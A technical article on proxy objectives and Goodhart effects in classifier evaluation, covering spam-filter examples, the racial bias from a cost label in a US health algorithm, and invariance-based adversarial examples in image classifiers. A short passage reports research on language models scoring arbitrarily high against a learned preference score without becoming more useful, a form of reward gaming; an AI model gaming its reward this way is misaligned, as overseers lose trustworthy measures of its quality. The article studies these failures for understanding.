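# Proxy objectives and misspecified metrics in the evaluation of classifiers

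## What a proxy is and how it can come apart from its target

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a spam filter sorts messages into "spam" and "not spam". Developers build most classifiers by machine learning, in which they collect examples with answers attached and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until its outputs fit those answers. The target is what the developers want the classifier to get right. They can seldom observe it directly, so they use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The answers attached to the examples are usually a proxy, and so are the number that training minimizes and the score people use to judge the finished program.

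People used proxies before machine learning existed. *Against Proxy Optimization*, by the philosopher Neth, gives the examples of schools tracking test scores in place of education and universities counting citations in place of good research. Often no better measure is available, and a rough one is more useful than none. Problems tend to start when people optimize heavily for the proxy, as they do when they train a model.

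### The chain from target to metric

A mail provider wants to keep unwanted messages out of its customers' inboxes. The target is whether the recipient wants the message. The provider has no record of that, so it relies on the "report spam" button instead. It labels a message "spam" if the recipient reported it and "not spam" otherwise. A label is the recorded answer for an example, and it can differ from the true answer. Many people delete junk without reporting it. People also don't report fraudulent messages that fool them, so some of the most dangerous spam is labeled "not spam".

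Training also needs a number to minimise, which practitioners call the training objective or loss. The natural choice would be the share of messages that the filter gets wrong. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) point out in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* that minimising this share directly is computationally intractable. Developers therefore minimise a smoother substitute, often logistic loss. If the filter gives each message a score, the logistic loss on a message is log₂(1 + e^(−α)), where α is the size of the score, positive if the score falls on the side of the label and negative if it falls on the other side.

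Training on logistic loss can favour a filter that makes more mistakes. Say two filters differ on only two messages. Filter A gets both narrowly wrong (α = −0.1 each), for a total loss of about 2.1. Filter B gets one right with great confidence (α = 5) and the other wrong with equal confidence (α = −5), for a total of about 7.2. Filter A has the lower loss but makes twice as many mistakes on these messages. Zhang and colleagues consider only losses that have classification calibration, which means that wherever one class is more probable than the other, predicting the less probable class must give a higher average loss. This ensures that a function with the lowest possible loss also has the lowest possible error rate, but the guarantee applies only to the best of all conceivable functions, and no real filter reaches that standard.

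*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025), a position paper on general-purpose AI, divides a real filter's shortfall into three parts. Approximation error arises because the available family of filters may not contain the best one. Estimation error arises because the algorithm learns from a finite sample of mail rather than all the mail the filter will meet. Optimisation error arises because the algorithm stops before it reaches the minimum. The paper's example of estimation error is an image classifier that learned to recognise insects from nature photographs and fails when the insect sits on an unusual background, because it had also learned to respond to foliage.

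Maier and colleagues assume that none of the three errors can be negative. But optimisation error can be negative, because a filter whose training stopped early can do better on new mail than the exact minimiser of the training loss. Developers often stop early for that reason. Maier and colleagues are still right that any mismatch between the objective and what the developers meant by it would remain even if all three errors were eliminated.

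The last link is the evaluation metric, the number by which people judge or compare trained classifiers. For the spam filter, suppose the metric is accuracy on messages that the provider kept out of training. Testing on these messages is a good check on estimation error, but it doesn't correct the labels, because the test labels come from the same button. A filter that lets the convincing fraud through gets credit for a correct answer, so the metric does not reveal the gap that opened at the first link. Accuracy also counts a blocked job offer and an advertisement in the inbox as equal errors, though few customers would consider them equally bad. The test messages also predate the filter's deployment, after which senders adapt to it and the mail changes, an effect that researchers call performativity.

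### Goodhart's law and its four variants

Goodhart's law is the usual name for the failure of proxies under pressure. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The most quoted version comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." (Her "target" is the proxy, the number that people aim at.) Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four of the mechanisms this slogan covers, but warn that the categories do not exactly match what Goodhart discussed and that they often occur together.

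Regressional Goodhart is the mildest and the only one that nobody can avoid. An imperfect proxy is the target plus some error, so whoever selects for a high proxy also selects for a high error. The arithmetic is short. Let an item's proxy score be u = t + e, where t is its target value and e is noise, and let the two be independent, both normal with mean zero and the same variance σ². Then

E[t | u] = Cov(t, u) / Var(u) × u = σ² / 2σ² × u = u/2.

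An item that scores u on the proxy has an expected target value of u/2, because t and e are statistically indistinguishable and each accounts on average for half of their sum. With less noise, the expected target value is closer to u. If the noise has a quarter of the target's variance, for example, it is 0.8u.

Suppose a developer trains many spam filters whose true accuracies average 95%, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. Testing each filter on its own sample of 475 messages adds sampling error of about one point. If the highest-scoring filter scores 98%, its expected true accuracy is about 96.5%. The developer should still pick that filter, because a higher score implies a higher expected accuracy, but should not expect it to be 98% accurate.

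With extremal Goodhart, selecting on the proxy can pick the wrong items, because the relation between proxy and target held over the ordinary range of values and selection moves outside that range. Suppose that messages with more links are more often spam, so a provider blocks the messages with the most links. The messages at the very top of that list may be weekly digests that customers asked for. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. Sometimes the developers fitted too simple a relation to a limited range, such as a straight line when the true relation was a curve. In other cases a different process generates the extreme values, as with the digests.

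Selection alone can produce both of these effects, but causal Goodhart requires an intervention. For example, an email provider might notice that good spam filters go with few complaints and move the "report spam" button into a submenu. Complaints would fall, but customers would receive as much spam as before. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation and compare it to a teacher changing the grades. An intervention can also affect a common cause of the proxy and the target. If a teacher coaches pupils in general test-taking, their scores on two tests may both rise, but each score then predicts the other less well.

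Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own aims. Spammers find out which words a filter penalises and misspell them, or open accounts and mark their own messages as "not spam". Incentives can also make a proxy diverge from its target without any hostility. A firm that pays its labellers by the message, for example, may get many careless labels. Manheim and Garrabrant call such cases the cobra effect, after a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras.

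### When optimising a proxy is harmful, useless or harmless

A list of the ways a proxy can diverge from its target does not show how bad the outcome will be. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that a positive correlation between proxy and target in some reference data does not establish that maximising the proxy maximises the target, and that Goodhart's law does not imply that every proxy becomes harmful.

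A small body of mathematical work aims to distinguish these cases. It models the proxy M as the target G plus a discrepancy ξ, so that M = G + ξ. Optimisation means keeping only the items, such as messages or whole classifiers, whose M exceeds a threshold m, and then raising m. The question is what happens to the average G of the remaining items. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, answered this for discrepancies independent of the target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the independence assumption and distinguished four outcomes.

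| Outcome as the threshold rises | Correlation of proxy and target among the items kept | Average target among the items kept |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart effect | Stays positive | Rises to its maximum |
| Benign (harmless) | Falls to zero | Rises to its maximum |
| Weak (useless beyond some point) | Not part of the definition | Stays below a level short of its maximum |
| Strong (harmful) | Not part of the definition | Falls to its minimum |

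The outcome depends largely on the tails of the two distributions. Extreme values are uncommon in a heavy-tailed distribution, such as a power law, and extremely rare in a light-tailed one, such as the normal distribution.

If the target G and the discrepancy ξ are jointly normal with variances a and b and covariance c, Majka and El-Mhamdi show that the average target among the items kept grows like (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) × m. Equal variances and zero covariance give m/2, the same half as in the regressional example. The normal case is benign because the target keeps improving without limit, even though its correlation with the proxy among the items kept falls to zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi state this result for a target with a larger variance than the discrepancy, but the formula gives the same result whenever a + c is positive. Since a + c is the covariance of G and M, a proxy that is positively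 correlated with the target at the outset never becomes harmful when the quantities are jointly normal.

Majka and El-Mhamdi's harmful case has a light-tailed (exponential) target and a power-law discrepancy that tends to be large where the target is small. Very high proxy values then come almost entirely from the discrepancy, and the average target falls towards zero, its minimum. This harm depends on the relationship between the discrepancy and the target as well as on the heavy tail. With the same kinds of tail and an independent discrepancy, they list the outcome as weak, meaning that extreme selection on the proxy stops being informative but does not drive the target to its minimum. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, found something similar for language models trained against a learned score of human preference. With heavy-tailed error in the score, some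 models can reach arbitrarily high scores and be no more useful than the original model. The scoring models they measured were consistent with light tails.

The difference between heavy-tailed and normal discrepancies is large in practice. As a rule of thumb for heavy-tailed discrepancies, El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest keeping at least a fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and target. At a correlation of 0.99, that means keeping at least 14%, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal discrepancies, their rough limit at a correlation of 0.99 is about one candidate in fifty billion.

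These results rest on assumptions that matter for classifiers. They describe the limit as the threshold rises without bound, and they include no adversary. They also depend on the joint distribution of target and discrepancy, neither of which is observed in practice. Common metrics such as accuracy lie between 0 and 1, so they have no heavy tails. The dependence between target and discrepancy still matters for bounded metrics, which can do harm if the discrepancy is largest for the worst classifiers.

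Neth studies a different kind of proxy, one that leaves out part of the target. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the target depends on several features, resources are finite, and the proxy counts only some of the features. Maximising the proxy drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible value, because any resources spent on those features could go to the ones the proxy counts. For example, a spam filter whose developers reward it only for catching spam will eventually block every message.

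Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started. In one of Neth's examples, the target is x + y, the proxy is x alone, and the feasible combinations satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, with x and y both at least zero. Maximising x gives a total of about 4.25, which is a loss for someone who started at x = y = 3 (a total of 6) but a small gain for someone who started at x = y = 2 (a total of 4). Neth's condition for harm is therefore that some omitted feature matters so much that minimising it makes things worse than the status quo, whatever values the other features take.

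The remedy Neth finds most plausible is to stop optimising once things get worse. This requires some sense of whether the target is improving or declining, even without a measurement of it. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) similarly finds that a proxy that leads a sufficiently capable AI agent to disaster can still bring gains if the agent's designers constrain its capabilities enough.

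### The labelling oracle and the two kinds of error

One family of proxies leaves out the right answer itself. For inputs that nobody has labelled, researchers define the right answer using an imaginary labelling oracle. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) defines this oracle as a function that returns the true label of any input, or a "garbage class" if the input has none, such as a scribble among handwritten digits. In practice, a panel of people stands in for the oracle.

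A classifier can make errors both on input changes that alter the oracle's answer and on changes that do not. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) describes the two errors as too much invariance to changes that are relevant to the task and too much sensitivity to changes that are irrelevant. For example, a spam filter is too sensitive if its label flips from "spam" to "not spam" when a spammer writes "fr3e" for "free", since the message is still unwanted. It is too invariant if it still labels a message "not spam" when a fraudster copies a genuine bank message and changes only the account number, since that change turns a wanted message into a fraud. When someone constructs such inputs on purpose, the altered spam is a sensitivity-based adversarial example (Jacobsen and colleagues say "perturbation-based") and the altered bank message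 is an invariance-based one.

The same mistake can count as excess invariance or excess sensitivity, depending on which message the fraud is compared with. The filter shows excess invariance when the fraud that got through is compared with the bank's genuine message. If the filter had caught an earlier draft of the same fraud, it would show excess sensitivity when the two versions are compared. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point formally and conclude that the two views are complementary.

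Excess sensitivity is easier to test than excess invariance, however. To test for excess sensitivity, a researcher makes changes presumed too small to matter and checks whether the output changes, without relabeling anything. To test for excess invariance, the researcher needs the oracle's answer for every altered input, which means paying people to label them. According to Tramèr and colleagues, definitions that rely on the oracle proved hard to work with, so researchers customarily limit the size of the change and assume that the true label stays the same. The digit classifiers discussed later show what happens when that assumption fails. The easier measurement is therefore how often a classifier's answer stays the same, which is a measure of invariance.

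### An invariance is not a label

Suppose a balanced test set has 1,000 messages, half of them spam, and each message is paired with a slightly altered copy. The invariance score is the share of pairs on which a filter gives the same answer for both messages. A filter that answers "not spam" to everything scores 100%, the maximum, but its accuracy is only 50%. A filter with 98% accuracy whose answer changes on 30 of the pairs scores 97%, so ranking by invariance would favor the useless filter. The proxy's error depends on the filter being scored, and it overstates quality most for the one that gives every message the same answer.

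Zhang and colleagues give a starker version. They spread points evenly along a line and divide the line into narrow strips that alternate between two classes. Each point may move by up to one strip's width. Robust accuracy is the share of points to which a classifier gives the original label under every permitted move. A classifier that is right everywhere has a robust accuracy of zero, because every point can reach a strip of the other class. The best possible score is 50%, which a classifier gets by giving every point the same label.

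The paper presents this as a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, but the perfect classifier in the example scores zero because the moved points are marked against labels that no longer apply to them. Its answer changes exactly where the true answer changes, so an oracle would find no errors before or after the move.

Invariance is still useful when the classifier is right about the original input and the alteration does not change the true answer, because an unchanged output is then also right. The invariance score alone does not show whether either condition holds. TRADES, a training method that Zhang and colleagues propose, partly addresses this by using a weighted sum of two terms. The first compares the output with the label, and the second compares the outputs on the original input and an altered copy, without using the label. In the strips example, the solution approaches the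 perfect classifier as the weight shifts towards the first term, and the constant classifier as it shifts towards the second.

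## Health-care cost used as a label for medical need

Many health systems in the United States run care management programmes that give patients with complex illnesses dedicated nurses, extra primary care appointments and help with coordinating their treatment. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide whom to enrol. By industry estimates, such software scores roughly 200 million people a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one of the largest of these products in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (2019) and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. The disparity came from the label, because the developers had trained the algorithm to predict what a patient would cost, and hospitals used its output as a measure of how much care the patient needed.

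### From benefit to need to cost

Ideally, a hospital would enrol the patients the programme would help most. To find them, it would have to compare each patient's health with and without the programme, but it can observe only one of the two. Health systems therefore assume that the patients with the greatest needs benefit most. Need is also hard to measure, so developers predict cost instead.

Cost seemed a reasonable label because sicker patients use more care on average, insurance claims record what that care cost, and one aim of the programmes is to save money. It was also the industry standard. In 2016, the Society of Actuaries evaluated ten of the most widely used algorithms by how accurately they predicted cost, so its test had the same flaw as the label, as in the spam filter example.

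The algorithm in the study used one year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, to predict the patient's total medical spending in the next year. The developers left race out of the inputs. The hospital classified patients by their scores, automatically identifying those above the 97th percentile for enrolment and asking doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

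### Illness at equal scores

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital for 2013 to 2015. All were insured. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

A count of diagnoses is an imperfect measure of illness, because people who seldom see a doctor collect fewer diagnoses. If Black patients have less access to care, however, counting diagnoses understates the gap. At equal scores, Black patients also had worse clinical measurements for blood pressure, diabetes, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Based on earlier clinical research, these differences correspond to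 differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

Black patients made up 17.7% of the group above the automatic cut-off. To estimate what the share would be without the gap in health, Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation that replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share rose to 46.5%. This figure is best read as a measure of the disparity, because it came from a simulation that used patients' actual illnesses, which a working algorithm can only predict. When the researchers trained a model to predict illness, 26.7% of its highest-risk group was Black.

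### Why accuracy on cost hid the error

The algorithm showed almost no racial bias when evaluated against its own label, cost. Its scores were well calibrated, meaning that patients with the same score went on to have about the same average costs whatever their race. At the median score, Black patients averaged $5,147 in costs and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059.

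Cost was a flawed label for need because equally sick patients had different costs. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year on average than white patients. They had lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Obermeyer and colleagues point to two broad explanations. Poorer patients face obstacles to care even when they have insurance, such as transport, work and child care. Race may also affect care directly, through discrimination by doctors or patients' distrust of the health system. In one trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or white doctors, those with Black doctors took up more of the preventive care their doctors recommended.

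A little algebra shows why better prediction would not have helped. Suppose that a white patient with h chronic conditions costs a × h dollars a year, and a Black patient with the same conditions costs a × h − d. If a perfect predictor of cost gives two patients the same score c, then

white patient: h = c/a
Black patient: h = (c + d)/a.

The Black patient has d/a more conditions, or 0.9 more if each condition adds a = $2,000 and the shortfall is d = $1,800. Real costs are not this linear, but the gap in the example does not come from prediction error, so more data or a more powerful model would not remove it. Leaving out race did not prevent the gap either, presumably because past costs and patterns of treatment carried much of the same information.

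The gap between cost and medical need differed between the two groups across the whole range of scores, so this failure also did not require the extreme selection behind some of the Goodhart effects described earlier. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that bias from mismeasured proxies is distinct from other kinds of algorithmic bias and harder to detect.

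### What happened when the label changed

To isolate the effect of the label, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions that flared up during the year. They tested the models on a third of the patients, kept out of training. The table describes the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's scores.

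| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model did best on the label it was trained to predict, but the differences were modest. Training on chronic conditions instead of total cost lowered the high-risk group's share of costs by 4.4 percentage points and raised its share of illness by 4.3, yet it nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the group. The larger share of illness is evidence that chronic conditions are the better label, because the programme exists to manage that illness. The higher proportion of Black patients is not in itself evidence of this.

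Although avoidable cost is still a measure of spending, it closed more than half the gap between the other two models in the proportion of Black patients. This is probably because people receive emergency and hospital care even when they have trouble seeing a specialist. A better proxy could therefore still be based on cost.

Doctors had a say in enrolment and could have corrected the scores, but they did so only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and choosing those with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

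After finishing their analysis, Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on about 3.7 million patients nationwide. By one measure, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then replaced the cost label with an index that combined health and cost, keeping the same inputs and training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The test somewhat favoured the new label, because it measured success by health, which the new index included. Still, the result supports the researchers' conclusion that developers can fix this kind of bias without a new training method.

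It is less clear how much practice has changed since then. In 2019 the researchers were working unpaid with the manufacturer on a broader health label for a future version. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) still describes tools that predict cost in place of health as widely deployed, but the documents it cites for this date from 2019 and 2022, so it is weak evidence about current use.

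### The defence of proxy labels

A manufacturer could defend the cost label by arguing that nobody can observe need directly and that a count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. Obermeyer and colleagues accept much of this, writing that health has no single precise measure and that a developer could justify any of their three labels as a guide to who would benefit. Liu and colleagues add that the cost label was not a naive mistake. Hospitals collect much of their data for insurance billing, so cost is what they have on record.

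In other fields, developers may use a proxy because the target is subjective or too rare to learn from. *Conscientious Classification* (d'Alessandro, O'Neil and LaGatta, 2019) gives the example of predicting who will be a "good" employee, which an employer might define by punctuality, performance reviews or time in the job. Rarity is the problem for a developer who wants to predict violent crime but has few examples, and who may add petty offences to the same label. Because petty offences are more common, they dominate the training data. If they correlate with race and violent crime does not, the classifier will discriminate, even though predicting violent crime alone would not have caused it to.

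Developers do need some proxy, as the defence holds, but proxies differ in how large their errors are and whom those errors affect. The hospital's existing records were enough to show that cost understated the needs of Black patients, and switching labels reduced predictive performance only slightly. Liu and colleagues distinguish targets that are fundamentally unobservable, such as whether someone has committed a crime, from those that are unmeasured only because of practical barriers, such as detailed health needs. The defence is weaker for the second kind when a hospital could pay for a better proxy.

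Developers can also gather evidence for a proxy without observing the target. Liu and colleagues suggest checking whether a conclusion holds across several proxies and under different plausible assumptions about how the proxy relates to the target. The finding of racial bias passes the first check because it held for both chronic conditions and clinical measurements. Agreement between proxies is weaker evidence when they share a source of error. Arrest and conviction records, for instance, both depend on where the police look for crime.

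### When the label is right but the treatment differs

Replacing cost with illness fixes a label that measured the wrong kind of thing, but even a label of the right kind can mislead. It records what happened under past treatment, while the decision depends on what would happen under a different treatment. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, calls this mismatch target specification bias.

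Tal's main example dates from 1995, when the computer scientist Rich Caruana was working on algorithms to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. The label was whether the patient died. Given a randomly chosen patient who died and another who survived, Caruana's neural network had a 0.86 probability of rating the one who died as riskier. But a second algorithm, trained on the same data to produce readable rules, learned a rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors gave a likely explanation. Because they knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, they often sent these patients straight to intensive care, where aggressive treatment lowered their death rate. An algorithm that treated the low death rate as a sign of low risk would have given patients with asthma lower priority for the care that kept them alive.

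As a hypothetical example, suppose that 20% of asthmatics with pneumonia would die if treated at home and 5% if treated in intensive care, and that doctors send 95% of them to intensive care. Their recorded death rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%. If 10% of other patients would die at home and 6% in hospital, and doctors admit half of them, their recorded death rate is 8%. Asthmatics therefore look safer in the records, although they would be twice as likely as other patients to die if treated at home.

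A better label fixes the error in the cost case because the hospital already had data on illness, so the developers could train on those data instead. It would not fix the error in the asthma example, where every death is already recorded and correctly counted. The missing information is how asthmatics who went to intensive care would have fared at home, and no hospital has a record of that. More data from the same hospital would not help, because its doctors would go on treating asthmatics differently.

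Estimating the missing outcomes requires assumptions about how treatment affected the recorded ones. Researchers can compare asthmatics who received different care, but only if some received ordinary care and the records include everything that influenced both the doctors' choice of care and the patients' outcomes. A randomised trial would remove the need to record all those influences, but it would mean withholding intensive care from people who need it.

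Tal recommends borrowing from metrology, the science of measurement. The official definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free from all outside disturbance, a condition no laboratory can achieve. Metrologists therefore estimate how far each atomic clock departs from the ideal and include the uncertainty when they report its accuracy. Tal wants developers of medical algorithms to report accuracy in the same way, relative to the outcome doctors want to know. This standard is sensible but harder to meet in medicine. Physicists can vary the density of the atoms in a clock and use theory to work out its rate at zero density, but doctors often can't vary treatment so freely.

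Retraining the algorithm on chronic conditions gives a better measure of need, but it does not test the assumption that patients with the greatest needs benefit most from the care management programme. An extra nurse may do little for a very sick patient but may keep a moderately sick one out of hospital.

### Proxy labels in other public decisions

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) proposes a statistical test for whether an algorithm predicts the wrong outcome, and collects several cases from public agencies. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wanted to detect benefit fraud but used inaccurate claims as its proxy, which combined deliberate fraud with honest mistakes. Investigators later found that the algorithm's errors varied systematically with characteristics such as age and disability. St George's Medical School in London used past admissions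 decisions as a proxy for merit, and its algorithm learned to screen out women and ethnic minorities.

Courts use risk assessments that predict re-arrest as a proxy for reoffending. Liu and colleagues, who call the general problem proxy-construct mismatch, note that arrests also reflect how crimes are reported and how heavily the police patrol an area. Past decisions can also leave some cases without a label. A court never learns whether a defendant it detained before trial would have appeared if released, and a bank never learns whether an applicant it rejected would have repaid the loan. Accuracy measured on the remaining cases may not hold for everyone the algorithm will score.

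Even an accurate prediction of the right outcome can be a poor guide to who should get help. One American programme predicted how long people would claim unemployment benefits and required those with the longest predicted claims to attend employment and training services. A 2003 study that Liu and colleagues discuss found that the predicted length of a claim was generally unrelated to how much the services helped. Officials may still have good moral reasons to serve the people at greatest risk first, but Liu and colleagues argue that they should then defend the choice on those grounds and not assume that it is also the most efficient.

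## Image classifiers whose outputs do not change when the object does

The hospitals' algorithm went wrong because its label recorded cost instead of illness, but a classifier can also go wrong when its labels are correct. Jacobsen and colleagues found that image classifiers trained with no attempt to make them robust can give identical outputs for pictures of different objects. They attribute much of this to the training objective, which does not push a network to use more of each image once it can predict the training labels.

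Every image classifier needs some invariance. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and a classifier with 1,000 classes reduces them to 1,000 scores, so many different images must share the same scores. This is harmless if those images all show the same object, such as one dog in different poses.

### Joining parts of two images

An ordinary network discards information at each layer, which makes it hard to work out which images get the same scores. Jacobsen and colleagues therefore built a network, the "fully invertible RevNet", that discards nothing until the last step. It turns an image x into a list z of as many numbers as x contains, and running it backwards recovers x exactly. A small part of z, called z_s, contains the scores (logits), one for each class. The rest of z is called z_n and does not affect the classification.

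To test the network, they take two images, say a dog and a bird. They keep z_s from the dog and z_n from the bird, join the two parts and run the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s of the dog, z_n of the bird).

The new image x* has the same logits as the dog image, so the network assigns both images the same class probabilities. This is true of any network built this way, whatever it has learned. The experiment shows what x* looks like. If the logits z_s contained everything that makes the picture a dog, x* would also show a dog, perhaps in different light. If x* shows a bird, it is an invariance-based adversarial example.

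The unusual design reduced accuracy only slightly by the standards of the time. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the network's top prediction was wrong for 29.5% of test images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19, 30.4% for ResNet-18 and 24.7% for ResNet-50, three widely used networks. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, its error rate was 0.39%.

### Spheres, digits and photographs

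The first test used an artificial task in which a formula gives the true answer. Each input was a point on one of two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, and the network had to classify each point by its sphere. It classified all 100,000 held-out points correctly, yet the researchers could move points from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing its predictions.

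A hand-written classifier for two concentric spheres in 100 dimensions, with radii 1 and 10, shows how a classifier's output can stay the same when the object changes. It computes a point's distance from the centre without the last coordinate and labels the point "outer" if the result exceeds 5.5. The last coordinate of a random point on the outer sphere is typically about 1, so the other 99 give a distance of about √(100 − 1) ≈ 9.95. The classifier mislabels an outer point only if its last coordinate exceeds √(100 − 5.5²) ≈ 8.4 in size, which almost never happens by chance, so testing it on more random points would not reveal the fault. But raising the last coordinate of a point on the inner sphere to about 9.95 moves the point to the outer sphere, and the classifier still labels it "inner".

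On MNIST and ImageNet, the joined images looked like the image that supplied z_n. The researchers could pair almost any picture with almost any set of logits, and they show pictures of several different objects to which the network assigns identical probabilities across all 1,000 classes. The paper supports this with example pictures but gives no success rate, and no panel of people labelled the results.

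Jacobsen and colleagues ran a similar test on a ResNet-152, a standard, non-invertible network, to check whether the invertible design had caused the failure. They started from one image and adjusted its pixels in 3,000 small steps, with no limit on the total change, to bring its 1,000 logits close to those of another image. The logits matched only approximately, but as with the invertible network, the two images still showed different objects. *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models* (2023) later found continuous paths between very different-looking images along which common vision models stay almost equally confident of the first image's class.

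A related failure occurs in vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three such models all gave a wrong answer with more than 99% confidence. In each case, the answer barely changed when the researchers removed the relevant part of the picture. These cases were chosen as illustrations, so they do not show how common the failure is.

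### What cross-entropy leaves unrewarded

Most classifiers with many classes are trained to minimize cross-entropy, which extends the logistic loss described earlier. The loss on an image is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the network gives to the recorded label, so the loss is zero when p = 1.

Jacobsen and colleagues explain the failure in terms of mutual information, which is how much learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is measured in bits and is zero if the two quantities are unrelated. With ten equally common digits, the uncertainty about the label y is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits. A legible image x removes all of it, so I(y;x) ≈ 3.3 bits.

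Since the network is invertible, z_s and z_n together hold exactly the information in x. The chain rule of mutual information splits this into two terms:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s).

The first term is the information the logits contain about the label, and the second is the information the unused part adds once the logits are known. Cross-entropy acts only on the first, because I(y;z_s) is at least the uncertainty about the label minus the average loss. As the loss approaches zero, I(y;z_s) approaches its maximum of 3.3 bits and the second term approaches zero, leaving nothing for further training to improve.

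However, z_n can contain a lot of information about the label even when it adds none to z_s, because the two parts can hold the same information. For example, if every training image had one bright pixel at the edge whose position identified the digit, the network could put that pixel in z_s and the digit's whole shape in z_n. The logits would then carry all 3.3 bits, and the loss could be zero. If someone replaced a 3 with a 7 and left the pixel unchanged, the outputs would not change.

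Measurements on ordinary MNIST fit this account. A second classifier trained on z_n alone had a test error of 0.34%, slightly lower than the 0.39% of the network's own logits. The part that the network did not use therefore contained nearly everything needed to recognise the digit.

### A loss that penalises unused information

The proposed remedy, independence cross-entropy, adds this second classifier to the training process. If p_s is the probability that the main network gives to the correct label and p_n is the probability that the second classifier gives to it from z_n, the loss on an image is

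−log p_s + log p_n.

The second classifier is trained to make p_n large. The main network is trained to make p_s large and p_n small, which it can do by moving label information out of z_n. An additional term encourages z_s and z_n to be statistically independent.

They support the method with a theorem about what happens when the images change after training. It has three assumptions:

- Training has succeeded completely, so z_n contains no information about the label.
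- The change in the images does not put any such information into z_n.
- Knowing z_n does not make z_s more informative about the label. This rules out cases where the label can be read only from the two parts together.

Under these assumptions, the chain rule (with the terms in the other order) gives I(y;x) = I(y;z_n) + I(y;z_s|z_n) = 0 + I(y;z_s|z_n) ≤ I(y;z_s) on the changed images. The logits cannot contain more information about the label than the image does, so the two sides must be equal, and the logits keep all the information about the label that the changed images still contain. The proof does not establish the stronger theorem as printed, which is that the logits keep all the information about the label that the original images contained. That theorem could not hold if the change made the digits illegible.

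A network can also keep the information and still give wrong answers. If a change in the images led it to classify every 3 as an 8 and every 8 as a 3, its logits could be as informative as before, but it would get all of those digits wrong.

Training did not fully meet the first assumption. The new loss raised the second classifier's test error from 0.34% to 27.7%, but guessing would give about 90%. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to information, z_n must still have held at least about 1.6 of the 3.3 bits. Even so, swapping z_n between images now changed a digit's style but not its identity, and the network's own test error stayed about the same, at 0.38%.

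The researchers then tested the method on two altered versions of MNIST. In one, a pixel at the edge of each training image encodes the digit, as in the example above, but the test images lack this pixel. In the other, each digit has its own type of background texture in training, but in the test images digits and textures are paired at random. All the networks had training errors close to zero.

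| Network and loss | Test error without the pixel | Test error with random textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, cross-entropy | 73.8% | 87.8% |
| Invertible network, cross-entropy | 57.1% | 73.7% |
| Invertible network, independence cross-entropy | 34.7% | 60.0% |

The paper reports an improvement of up to 38%, but that figure is relative to the ResNet. On the same invertible network, the new loss lowered the error by 22 percentage points in the first test and 14 in the second. These are large gains, but an error rate of 35% is still very poor for MNIST, and the paper tests the new loss only on digits.

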